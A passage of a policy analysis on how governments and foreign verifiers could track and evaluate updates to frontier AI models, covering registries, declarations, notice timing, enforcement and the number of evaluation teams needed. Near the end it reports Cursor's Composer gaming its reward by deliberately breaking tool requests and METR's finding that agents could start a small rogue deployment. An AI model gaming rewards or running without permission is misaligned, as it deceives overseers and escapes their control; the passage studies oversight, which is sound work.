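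Companies would have an incentive to put all their models into one family to avoid full entries. To counter this, the proposal would apply the strictest requirement on any member to the whole family. If one version became capable enough to need stronger cybersecurity, every version in the family would need it, which would give companies a reason to put very different models in separate families.

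McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration by fining developers a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed amount per day. Their main sanction, though, is to require business customers to check that the models they use are registered, and to fine customers that don't. This could be effective because a developer that skipped registration would lose its largest customers. But customers would catch only models whose names are missing from the registry. A bank that looked up heron-2 could find it registered even if the developer had replaced the weights behind that name the night before.

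### Agreements between governments

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the enforcement measures in eight plans for an international AI agreement. Four plans would require an authority's approval before a training run, and five would require reports on the use of computing power. No category covers notice of model updates, but the paper compares only measures for controlling hardware, so some of the plans may address updates elsewhere.

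Hardware controls could alert a verifier to a large new training run. They are less suited to detecting updates, because a round of post-training can use a small fraction of the original compute and changing a filter may need no training. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect hidden facilities to become harder to find as dangerous models require less compute. Satellites can reliably spot sites with about 10,000 high-end chips but might miss smaller ones.

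Baker and colleagues consider rules for models as well as chips, such as a requirement to test a model's usefulness for building weapons of mass destruction before wide deployment. They argue that, whatever the exact rule, much of the work is identifying which models, data and code a developer used so that someone can test them. They propose, in part, verifying that a declared model produced the outputs attributed to it. If inspectors could do this for a company's public service, they could detect an undeclared replacement of the model without waiting for a notice.

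That would be a much stronger check than a changelog, but it isn't ready. It would rely on security features in the chips, or on devices attached to them, that people could probably circumvent until researchers make more progress. Baker and colleagues also limit their scope to projects that use thousands of chips for months, to avoid intruding on smaller ones. Wide deployment of a popular model would probably fall within that scope, but a short round of post-training might not.

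Once a model is deployed, inspectors would need to monitor every running copy to check that the company is following its safety case (its argument that the model is safe enough to release), according to Scher and Thiergart. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and watching that data center closely. For a model like Claude, which customers can also reach through Amazon and Google, inspectors would probably need access to several companies' data centers. A notice from the developer could at least show them where a new version was about to run.

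### The declarations of November 2026

The Paris Call for AI safety and security dates from November 9, 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine countries and nine companies as signatories. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but not Google, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The United States and China are not among the countries. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

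Developers that signed the Call promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," and to have ways of shutting down models under their control. The text does not require them to revise their disclosures after a major update or to warn anyone beforehand. Its early-warning provisions concern serious incidents and signs of serious harm, not ordinary changes. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the Call as lacking teeth.

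The Call's signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This could still help with updates if each result included the exact snapshot and the test date, because inspectors could then see which released versions had no result. The Call doesn't require either detail.

On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a global framework for managing AI risks. The elements he listed include common approaches to testing, "basic transparency requirements" and independent evaluation of advanced models, but not notice of updates. He wanted countries to develop the framework within a year and share more information about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told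 the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Negotiators could include update notice under transparency, but they will be working under a new Secretary-General because Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

| Proposal | Trigger for updates | Timing | Recipient | Sanction |
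|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and Bucknall's triggers | A shift in capability or behavior past a threshold, or a changed component | Component changes logged within a fixed period | Mainly EU regulators | None of its own |
| McKernon and colleagues' registry | Any new version; full entry above a margin such as 20% | Before public release, with reviews twice a year | The national government; the public can check whether a model is registered | Fines, and customers may not use unregistered models |
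| Paris Call | None | No deadline | The public for capabilities and risks; governments and companies for incidents | None |
| UN framework | None among the elements Guterres listed | Framework wanted within a year | Undecided | Undecided |

### Notice before or after the change

A verifier who learns of an update beforehand can test it while there is still time to stop it. But waiting could delay urgent repairs. A two-week wait before OpenAI's emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt would have meant two more weeks of sycophantic answers. Advance notice of a security repair could also help attackers. If a company announced a week ahead that it would close a gap in its biology filter, anyone who knew how to exploit the gap would have a week to do so.

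A law could let companies make urgent safety fixes immediately and give notice within a day or so. The exception would need limits, or companies might call every release urgent. It could cover only a return to a version that inspectors have already checked, a tighter safeguard, or the repair of a newly discovered fault. The company would still have to evaluate the new system within a few weeks. The evaluation matters even for tighter safeguards, since the filter that blocked Jack Darcy's software in May 2025 harmed the abuse survivors it was presumably meant to protect.

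For planned updates, the risk of waiting is mostly commercial. Companies release new models within weeks of one another, and one that delayed a release by a month could lose customers. It could reduce this risk by first offering the new snapshot under a separate name, then moving its aliases and chatbot to it some weeks later, much as Google did with two of its aliases in January 2026.

Staging gives inspectors time to test a model before most people use it, but anyone who wants the new snapshot can get it on the first day. It would therefore suit an update that might make a model more sycophantic, because that harm grows with the number of users. It would be a poor safeguard against a model that could help one determined person build a weapon, so for that risk inspectors need notice and access early enough to finish their tests before any public release.

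### Which changes companies should report

A duty to report every change could bury important notices under trivial ones. A materiality trigger would exclude trivial changes, but a vague threshold such as "substantial" would let the company decide what to leave out. The three-part system is a reasonable compromise in which companies would log every change to a listed component but repeat a full evaluation only when measured behavior had changed enough.

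The log would be easier to use if it were machine-readable. A standard entry might give the name of the model, the time of the change, the component affected and the company's own test results. A verifier's software could then pick out changes to classifiers and ignore new fonts in the chat app. Only two of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall scored offer a machine-readable changelog.

Any threshold gives companies a reason to split a large change into small ones. The registry proposal is vulnerable to this because it compares each new version with the most capable one so far. If a company released four versions, each trained with 19% more compute than the last, none would reach the 20% margin, but the fourth would have used about twice as much compute as the original (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0). The reviews every six months might reveal the growth, but only after the company had released some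 of the versions.

The remedy is a cumulative threshold, which measures change from the last version that received a full evaluation. In the earlier example, five updates each lower Heron 2's refusal rate by two points, taking it from 95% to 85%. Suppose a fall of more than three points requires a new evaluation. If the company always compares with the previous version, it never has to repeat the evaluation. With a cumulative threshold, it must do so after the second update, when the rate reaches 91%, and again after the fourth, when it reaches 87%.

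The comparison should cover the whole serving stack. Otherwise, a company could weaken the system prompt one month, the classifier the next and the model's own refusals in the third, without any single component crossing its limit. The threshold also has to allow for chance. If a company sent 430 dangerous requests to each of two identical versions that refuse 95% of them, the second version's measured refusal rate would be more than three points lower about 2% of the time. The company could run a larger test before starting an expensive evaluation.

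### Public changelogs and confidential filings

Companies object that detailed notices could reveal trade secrets or weaknesses in their defenses. This concern is legitimate, since a note explaining exactly how a company had changed its cyberattack filter would interest both competitors and hackers. McKernon and colleagues recommend that registries stay confidential at first, partly because the results of risk assessments could show people how to misuse a model. They also expect AI companies to resist a confidential registry less than a public one.

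A foreign verifier may have no access to a confidential filing. A two-part notice would meet most of the objection. The public part would give the model's identifier, the date and the general kind of change, such as "safety classifier." The confidential part would explain the change and include the company's test results. Companies already sometimes choose to publish comparable facts, as OpenAI did with its image bug in September 2026.

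Even the public part of a notice could help attackers, who might try old tricks again when they saw that a classifier had changed. A company could delay publishing that part for a few days if it gave inspectors the full notice at once. Making the public part vaguer would be worse, because an inspector told only that "a safety component" had changed might have to repeat the tests for biology, cyberattacks and self-harm even if the company had altered just one filter.

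Another worry about confidential filings is that a company could later rewrite them. To address this, the company could publish a hash of each filing on the day it submits it. The hash wouldn't reveal the contents, but inspectors who were later shown the filing could check whether it matched the hash.

### Direct notice and notice through a government

Under a national registry, a foreign verifier would depend on the developer's government to pass on notices. McKernon and colleagues favor national registries because governments can enforce them, and they recommend sharing information across borders. This might work well among allies, but a rival would have to worry that the developer's government was delaying notices, removing details in the name of national security or protecting a company it regarded as a strategic asset.

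Direct notice avoids the intermediary, but the foreign body needs some way to make the company comply. The most obvious way is to set conditions on access to customers, as the EU already does. In a video message to the Barbados summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to sell in a country's market. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted sales to be conditional on buyers being able to cut off a model in an emergency. A small country has little bargaining power alone, but a group of countries could make the same update notice a condition of selling to any of them.

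This approach is weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies that don't serve customers in China have little to lose there, and their own government might forbid them from sending a Chinese agency details about their models. A treaty would therefore probably need a channel between governments, like New START's. Each government could check the notices it received against the public part of each notice. If a company told its customers about an update on Monday and its government hadn't passed on the notice by Friday, the other side would know that something had gone wrong.

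### Companies that leave updates out

A dishonest company could simply not report an update, and the methods for detecting changes from outside would catch only some omissions. Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. Brundage and colleagues estimate that skipping even a basic audit would save at least $300,000. If the largest possible fine were $1 million, as in California, and the company had a one in ten chance of being caught, the average fine would be at most $100,000, so on those numbers alone the company would save money by cheating. Under the EU's rules, the same chance of being caught would mean an average fine of up to €30 million for a company with €10 billion in revenue.

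A company that breaks the notice rules also risks damaging its reputation. The daily penalties in the registry proposal would give a company that had missed a deadline a reason to confess early. As well as fining the company, a regulator could suspend a model until the company had explained an unreported change. A foreign verifier usually can't impose these penalties itself, so an agreement would have to require the developer's government to investigate when the verifier presents good evidence.

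Employees may be the best source of such evidence for changes that leave little trace in a model's answers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Retraining a major model usually involves a team, but one engineer might be able to adjust a filter's threshold. Governments that signed the Paris Call promised secure channels for employees to report systemic risks without retaliation. An employee who knew about an unreported update could use such a channel, but if it led only to the company's own government, a foreign verifier might never hear about the update.

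## Whether the list of versions would be short enough to check

Even a complete list would be of little use to a foreign verifier that lacked the staff to work through it. The companies' records give enough dates to estimate how long the list would have been over the past year, and published evaluations give some idea of how long each version takes to test.

### A year of releases at four companies

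The count below covers December 1, 2025 to November 30, 2026. It includes every model that writes text, even if it also accepts images. It leaves out packaged agents that run on another model, and models for speech, pictures, video, search and robots. Each entry is one snapshot that the company apparently put into service during the year. Moving an alias adds an entry only if the alias now points to a snapshot with no name of its own. Two names count as two snapshots unless the company has made clear that they share weights, so the totals may be slightly high.

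| Company | New names open to all customers | Restricted models | Dates on which a moving name led to a new model | Logged fixes | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | 4 | 10 (ChatGPT aliases) | 2 | 34 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 4 | 0 | Not in its retirement table | 16 |
| Google, to October 13 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 49 | 8 | 20 | 2 | 72 |

OpenAI accounts for nearly half of the snapshots. Its ten ChatGPT entries each count as a snapshot because the models behind those aliases have no other public name. Only approved organizations can use its four restricted models, which are for cybersecurity and biology. The two fixes changed how three existing models handle images, so they call for a partial retest but not a new entry.

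Four of the 16 models that Anthropic added belong to its Mythos line. Anthropic's table lists each model's earliest retirement date, usually a year after launch, and these dates suggest that three Mythos models came out on the same days as three Fable models. If each pair shares its weights and differs only in safeguards, Anthropic released 13 snapshots, not 16.

Google's alias moves and redirects all led to models that already had their own names, so they add nothing to the total. DeepSeek, by contrast, deployed nine snapshots but introduced only four new model names, so an inspector who looked only for new names would have missed more than half of the snapshots.

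The four companies together released about 72 snapshots, of which a list of new, publicly available names would have shown 49.

### How long an evaluation takes

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected published figures on how much time outside evaluators have had to test new models. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

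| Evaluator | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| METR | o1-preview | 6 days |
| METR | GPT-4.5 | 7 days |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 weeks |
| METR | GPT-5 | 3 weeks |
| AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 days |
| AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 working days |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 1 week each |

These figures mostly reflect how much time the companies allowed before launch, so they are poor evidence that a week is enough. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Even three weeks was enough for only a partial evaluation of GPT-5. METR, which had access four weeks before release, tested whether the model could carry out three scenarios of serious harm, but did not assess its alignment, persuasiveness or usefulness for making weapons.

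The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks, so four weeks is a reasonable figure for a full evaluation and one week for a shallow one.

Scher and Thiergart noted that evaluators who start before release may not get the final version. AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR tested an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) of GPT-4.5. Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another two days later. If a company keeps training while outsiders test, one release may need two evaluations, or its only evaluation may cover a version nobody will use. Four weeks' notice helps only if the company also leaves the model unchanged for those four weeks.

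### Access before release

The US government can get about enough time to evaluate a model fully before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement in which developers give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before release. A full evaluation takes 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, so it would just fit. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't judge the details.

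Britain is the closest existing example of a foreign verifier with early access, but its position is weaker. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which was available only to some American organizations.

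*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration reversed its request in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) also quotes him telling Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." If a close ally can lose access for several weeks at the request of the developer's government, a rival can't plan its staffing around voluntary access.

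### American tests of Chinese models

Governments can also test foreign models without permission once they are public. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, and CAISI (2026) published an evaluation on May 1. DeepSeek had made the weights available for download, so CAISI ran them on rented graphics processors and could be sure the model stayed the same throughout. It checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own benchmark results.

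CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and natural science. It concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own results put it level with models about two months old. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them. The evaluation covered ability and cost but not how often the model refused dangerous requests. CAISI had no need to use DeepSeek's own service, so the evaluation also couldn't show how that service behaved.

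On August 13, 104 days after CAISI published its results, DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name deepseek-v4-pro. Willison had noticed the new snapshot on another company's service a day earlier (*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, 2026). He couldn't find an obvious announcement page or confirm that DeepSeek would release the weights. Until DeepSeek released them, a foreign government could not have repeated CAISI's method on the new model.

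CAISI and AISI ran into this difficulty with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23.

Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the evaluators ran only some of their cybersecurity tests and based their overall estimate of its ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

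On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes had tested the American models with safeguards off, to measure the most they could do. Kimi K3's safeguards happened not to stop it from attempting the attacks. If it had refused, its abilities would have remained uncertain. A Chinese institute testing Claude or GPT-6 would probably have that problem, and it could not download the weights later.

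Both evaluations were done quickly, within about a week of release, but neither institute could have warned anyone before the public got the model.

### How many teams the list would need

If each team evaluates one model at a time, without breaks, the number of teams is

teams = versions per year × weeks per evaluation / 52.

Checking Anthropic's 16 snapshots at four weeks each would take 16 × 4 / 52, or about 1.2 teams working year-round. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

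| Case | Versions per year | Weeks for each | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 16 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Five developers with Anthropic's release rate | 80 | 4 | 6.2 |
| All four companies in the count | 72 | 4 | 5.5 |
| The same four, with shallow evaluations | 72 | 1 | 1.4 |
| The same four, with full evaluations for a third of versions | 72 | 4 for 24, 1 for 48 | 2.8 |
| The same four, with three serving configurations for each snapshot | 216 | 4 | 16.6 |
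| One developer with daily updates | 365 | 4 | 28.1 |

A government that takes the problem seriously could staff six teams. Their 72 audits a year would cost about $22 million to $43 million, at Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their lowest level of audit. That number of audits would still be a large increase on what institutes do now. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments in total by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), and some of those may have been brief. Allied governments could share the work, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3.

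Releases arrive unevenly. The four companies released 11 of the 72 snapshots in September 2026. If every evaluation had started on the day of release and taken four weeks, ten would have been under way on September 28. To avoid a queue, a verifier would need about twice as many teams as the average rate of releases requires. Otherwise, it would have to decide which models could wait.

Some snapshots also disappear before an evaluation could finish. OpenAI replaced the ChatGPT models logged on March 3, May 5 and May 28, 2026 after 13, 23 and 27 days respectively, so a four-week evaluation that began on release day would have outlasted each of them. Adding teams wouldn't help, because each evaluation would still take four weeks. The verifier would need earlier access, a faster test, or a rule requiring the company to keep the old snapshot available until the evaluation ends.

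In the table, a materiality filter roughly halves the work, from 5.5 teams to 2.8, but someone has to decide which versions get only a week. The verifier could make that decision instead of the company by giving every new snapshot a short standard test and reserving the full evaluation for those with surprising results, plus a few chosen at random.

### Many configurations of one snapshot

Serving configurations could increase the workload much more than new weights do. In November 2026, DeepSeek let developers switch web search and a safety check on or off for deepseek-flash. Developers can also turn its reasoning on or off, so one model name covers eight combinations. The same month, OpenAI released four healthcare configurations, each pairing an existing model with software for clinical questions.

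An inspector doesn't need a full evaluation of every combination. To find out whether deepseek-flash could help with a cyberattack, the inspector could test it with reasoning and search on and the safety check off. If the model fails then, it is unlikely to succeed with fewer tools and more restrictions. The other settings matter mainly for testing the safeguards, which takes less time. This shortcut would probably keep the total much closer to 5.5 teams than to 16.6, but the inspector would need an account that can turn the safeguards off. Adding a tool should prompt a new test, because it could raise the model's abilities above the level the inspector measured.

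Changes to prompts and classifiers barely appear in the count. None of the entries that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek logged during the year records a new threshold for a text model's safety filter. The three companies have hundreds of millions of users between them, so it is very likely that they adjusted at least one. A notice duty could fill this gap with fairly little work if companies had to name the changed filter in each notice. If a company changed one filter every week and an inspector needed one working day to repeat the relevant refusal tests, the checks would take a fifth of one team's time.

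Routers are harder to list because one name can lead to several models. A company could still report which models a router can choose from and when its routing rules change. The inspector could then evaluate each model separately and send the router a sample of dangerous requests to see which models receive them. The list would remain usable, though results for the product as a whole would be less certain than those for any one model.

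### Models that the public can't reach

Companies use new models internally before they release them. In its safety report for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that was required before staff could use the model. It also reports that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without human guidance. A list that began with the public release on September 3 would have missed the period when Astra was already running inside the company.

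A notice duty could cover this period by requiring an entry when staff start using a new model for real work. Listing every training checkpoint would be pointless, since most are never used. But the verifier would have to rely on inspections or employees to learn about any models the company left out.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a way to assess companies at regular intervals instead of assessing each version they make. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment," in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust.

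If each assessment took four weeks, checking five companies four times a year would need about 1.5 teams, however many versions the companies used. But METR's arrangement with the four companies depended on goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. A foreign government would need much stronger rights than METR had.

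Eight of the 72 snapshots were restricted models, including two that OpenAI offers for cybersecurity work. These may be the ones a verifier most wants to examine, because OpenAI trained at least one of them specifically for tasks such as testing whether an attack works. A notice duty could put them on the list, but it wouldn't by itself give a verifier access to them. AISI, for example, knew about Mythos 5.1 but couldn't test it.

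A model derived from another company's model can be missing from both companies' lists. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features, built its Composer 2.5 model on the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A list of Moonshot's own releases would not include Composer, and Cursor might not count as a frontier developer under the American state laws. Requiring whoever serves a model to list it would solve this, but would bring many more companies into the system.

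### Products retrained within hours

Cursor also presents the most serious challenge to the idea of a list. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how the company uses its customers' reactions to improve Composer:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint and collects billions of tokens from customers' interactions with it.
2. It turns their reactions into reward signals, for example by checking whether they keep the model's edits.
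3. It uses those signals to adjust all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests and, if there are no significant declines, puts it into service.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. At that pace, Cursor could release up to 1,752 versions a year. If a team needed four weeks to check each version, checking them all would take about 135 teams. Two teams dividing the versions between them would have less than two and a half working hours for each. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, can change even faster. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that rolling out a checkpoint and collecting data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

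A four-week wait would slow this method down and make it less effective, because the training works best when the data come from the same model that Cursor is about to adjust. After four weeks, the data would come from a much older model.

Frequent small updates can also change behavior in ways nobody intended. Cursor's Composer model learned to make deliberately broken tool requests when it was likely to fail a task, because Cursor originally discarded those examples and so didn't penalize them. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. To catch such gradual drift, a verifier would need a threshold for cumulative change across updates.

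Requiring more notices can't give people enough time to check each version. Cursor could easily publish an automatic changelog entry every five hours, with a hash of the model's weights. The list would then be complete and each entry would identify an exact version, but nobody could evaluate a version before it went out of service.

The verifier could instead evaluate one reference checkpoint a month, which would need about 0.9 teams, and require automatic tests of every checkpoint in between. Cursor already tests each checkpoint before release, so adding a fixed set of dangerous requests should be practical. If the results moved too far from those of the reference checkpoint, the company would have to stop and wait for a full evaluation. This would resemble the FDA's advance approval of planned changes more than a list of versions. The verifier would be judging a training process and its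 limits, with only indirect evidence about the weights that answered a particular customer at a given time.

Even evaluating one reference checkpoint a month could become impractical if companies trained separate models for separate customers, which Cursor is exploring. With daily updates, a hundred customers would produce 36,500 versions a year from one product. Evaluating one reference checkpoint per customer each month would require 1,200 evaluations a year and about 92 teams.

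Cursor's methods are unusual for now. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain note that most other providers release new models under a new name every few months, and the four companies counted here averaged 18 snapshots each in a year. A list of their versions would be short enough for a well-funded verifier to check, but it would become too long if they adopted Cursor's methods for their main models.
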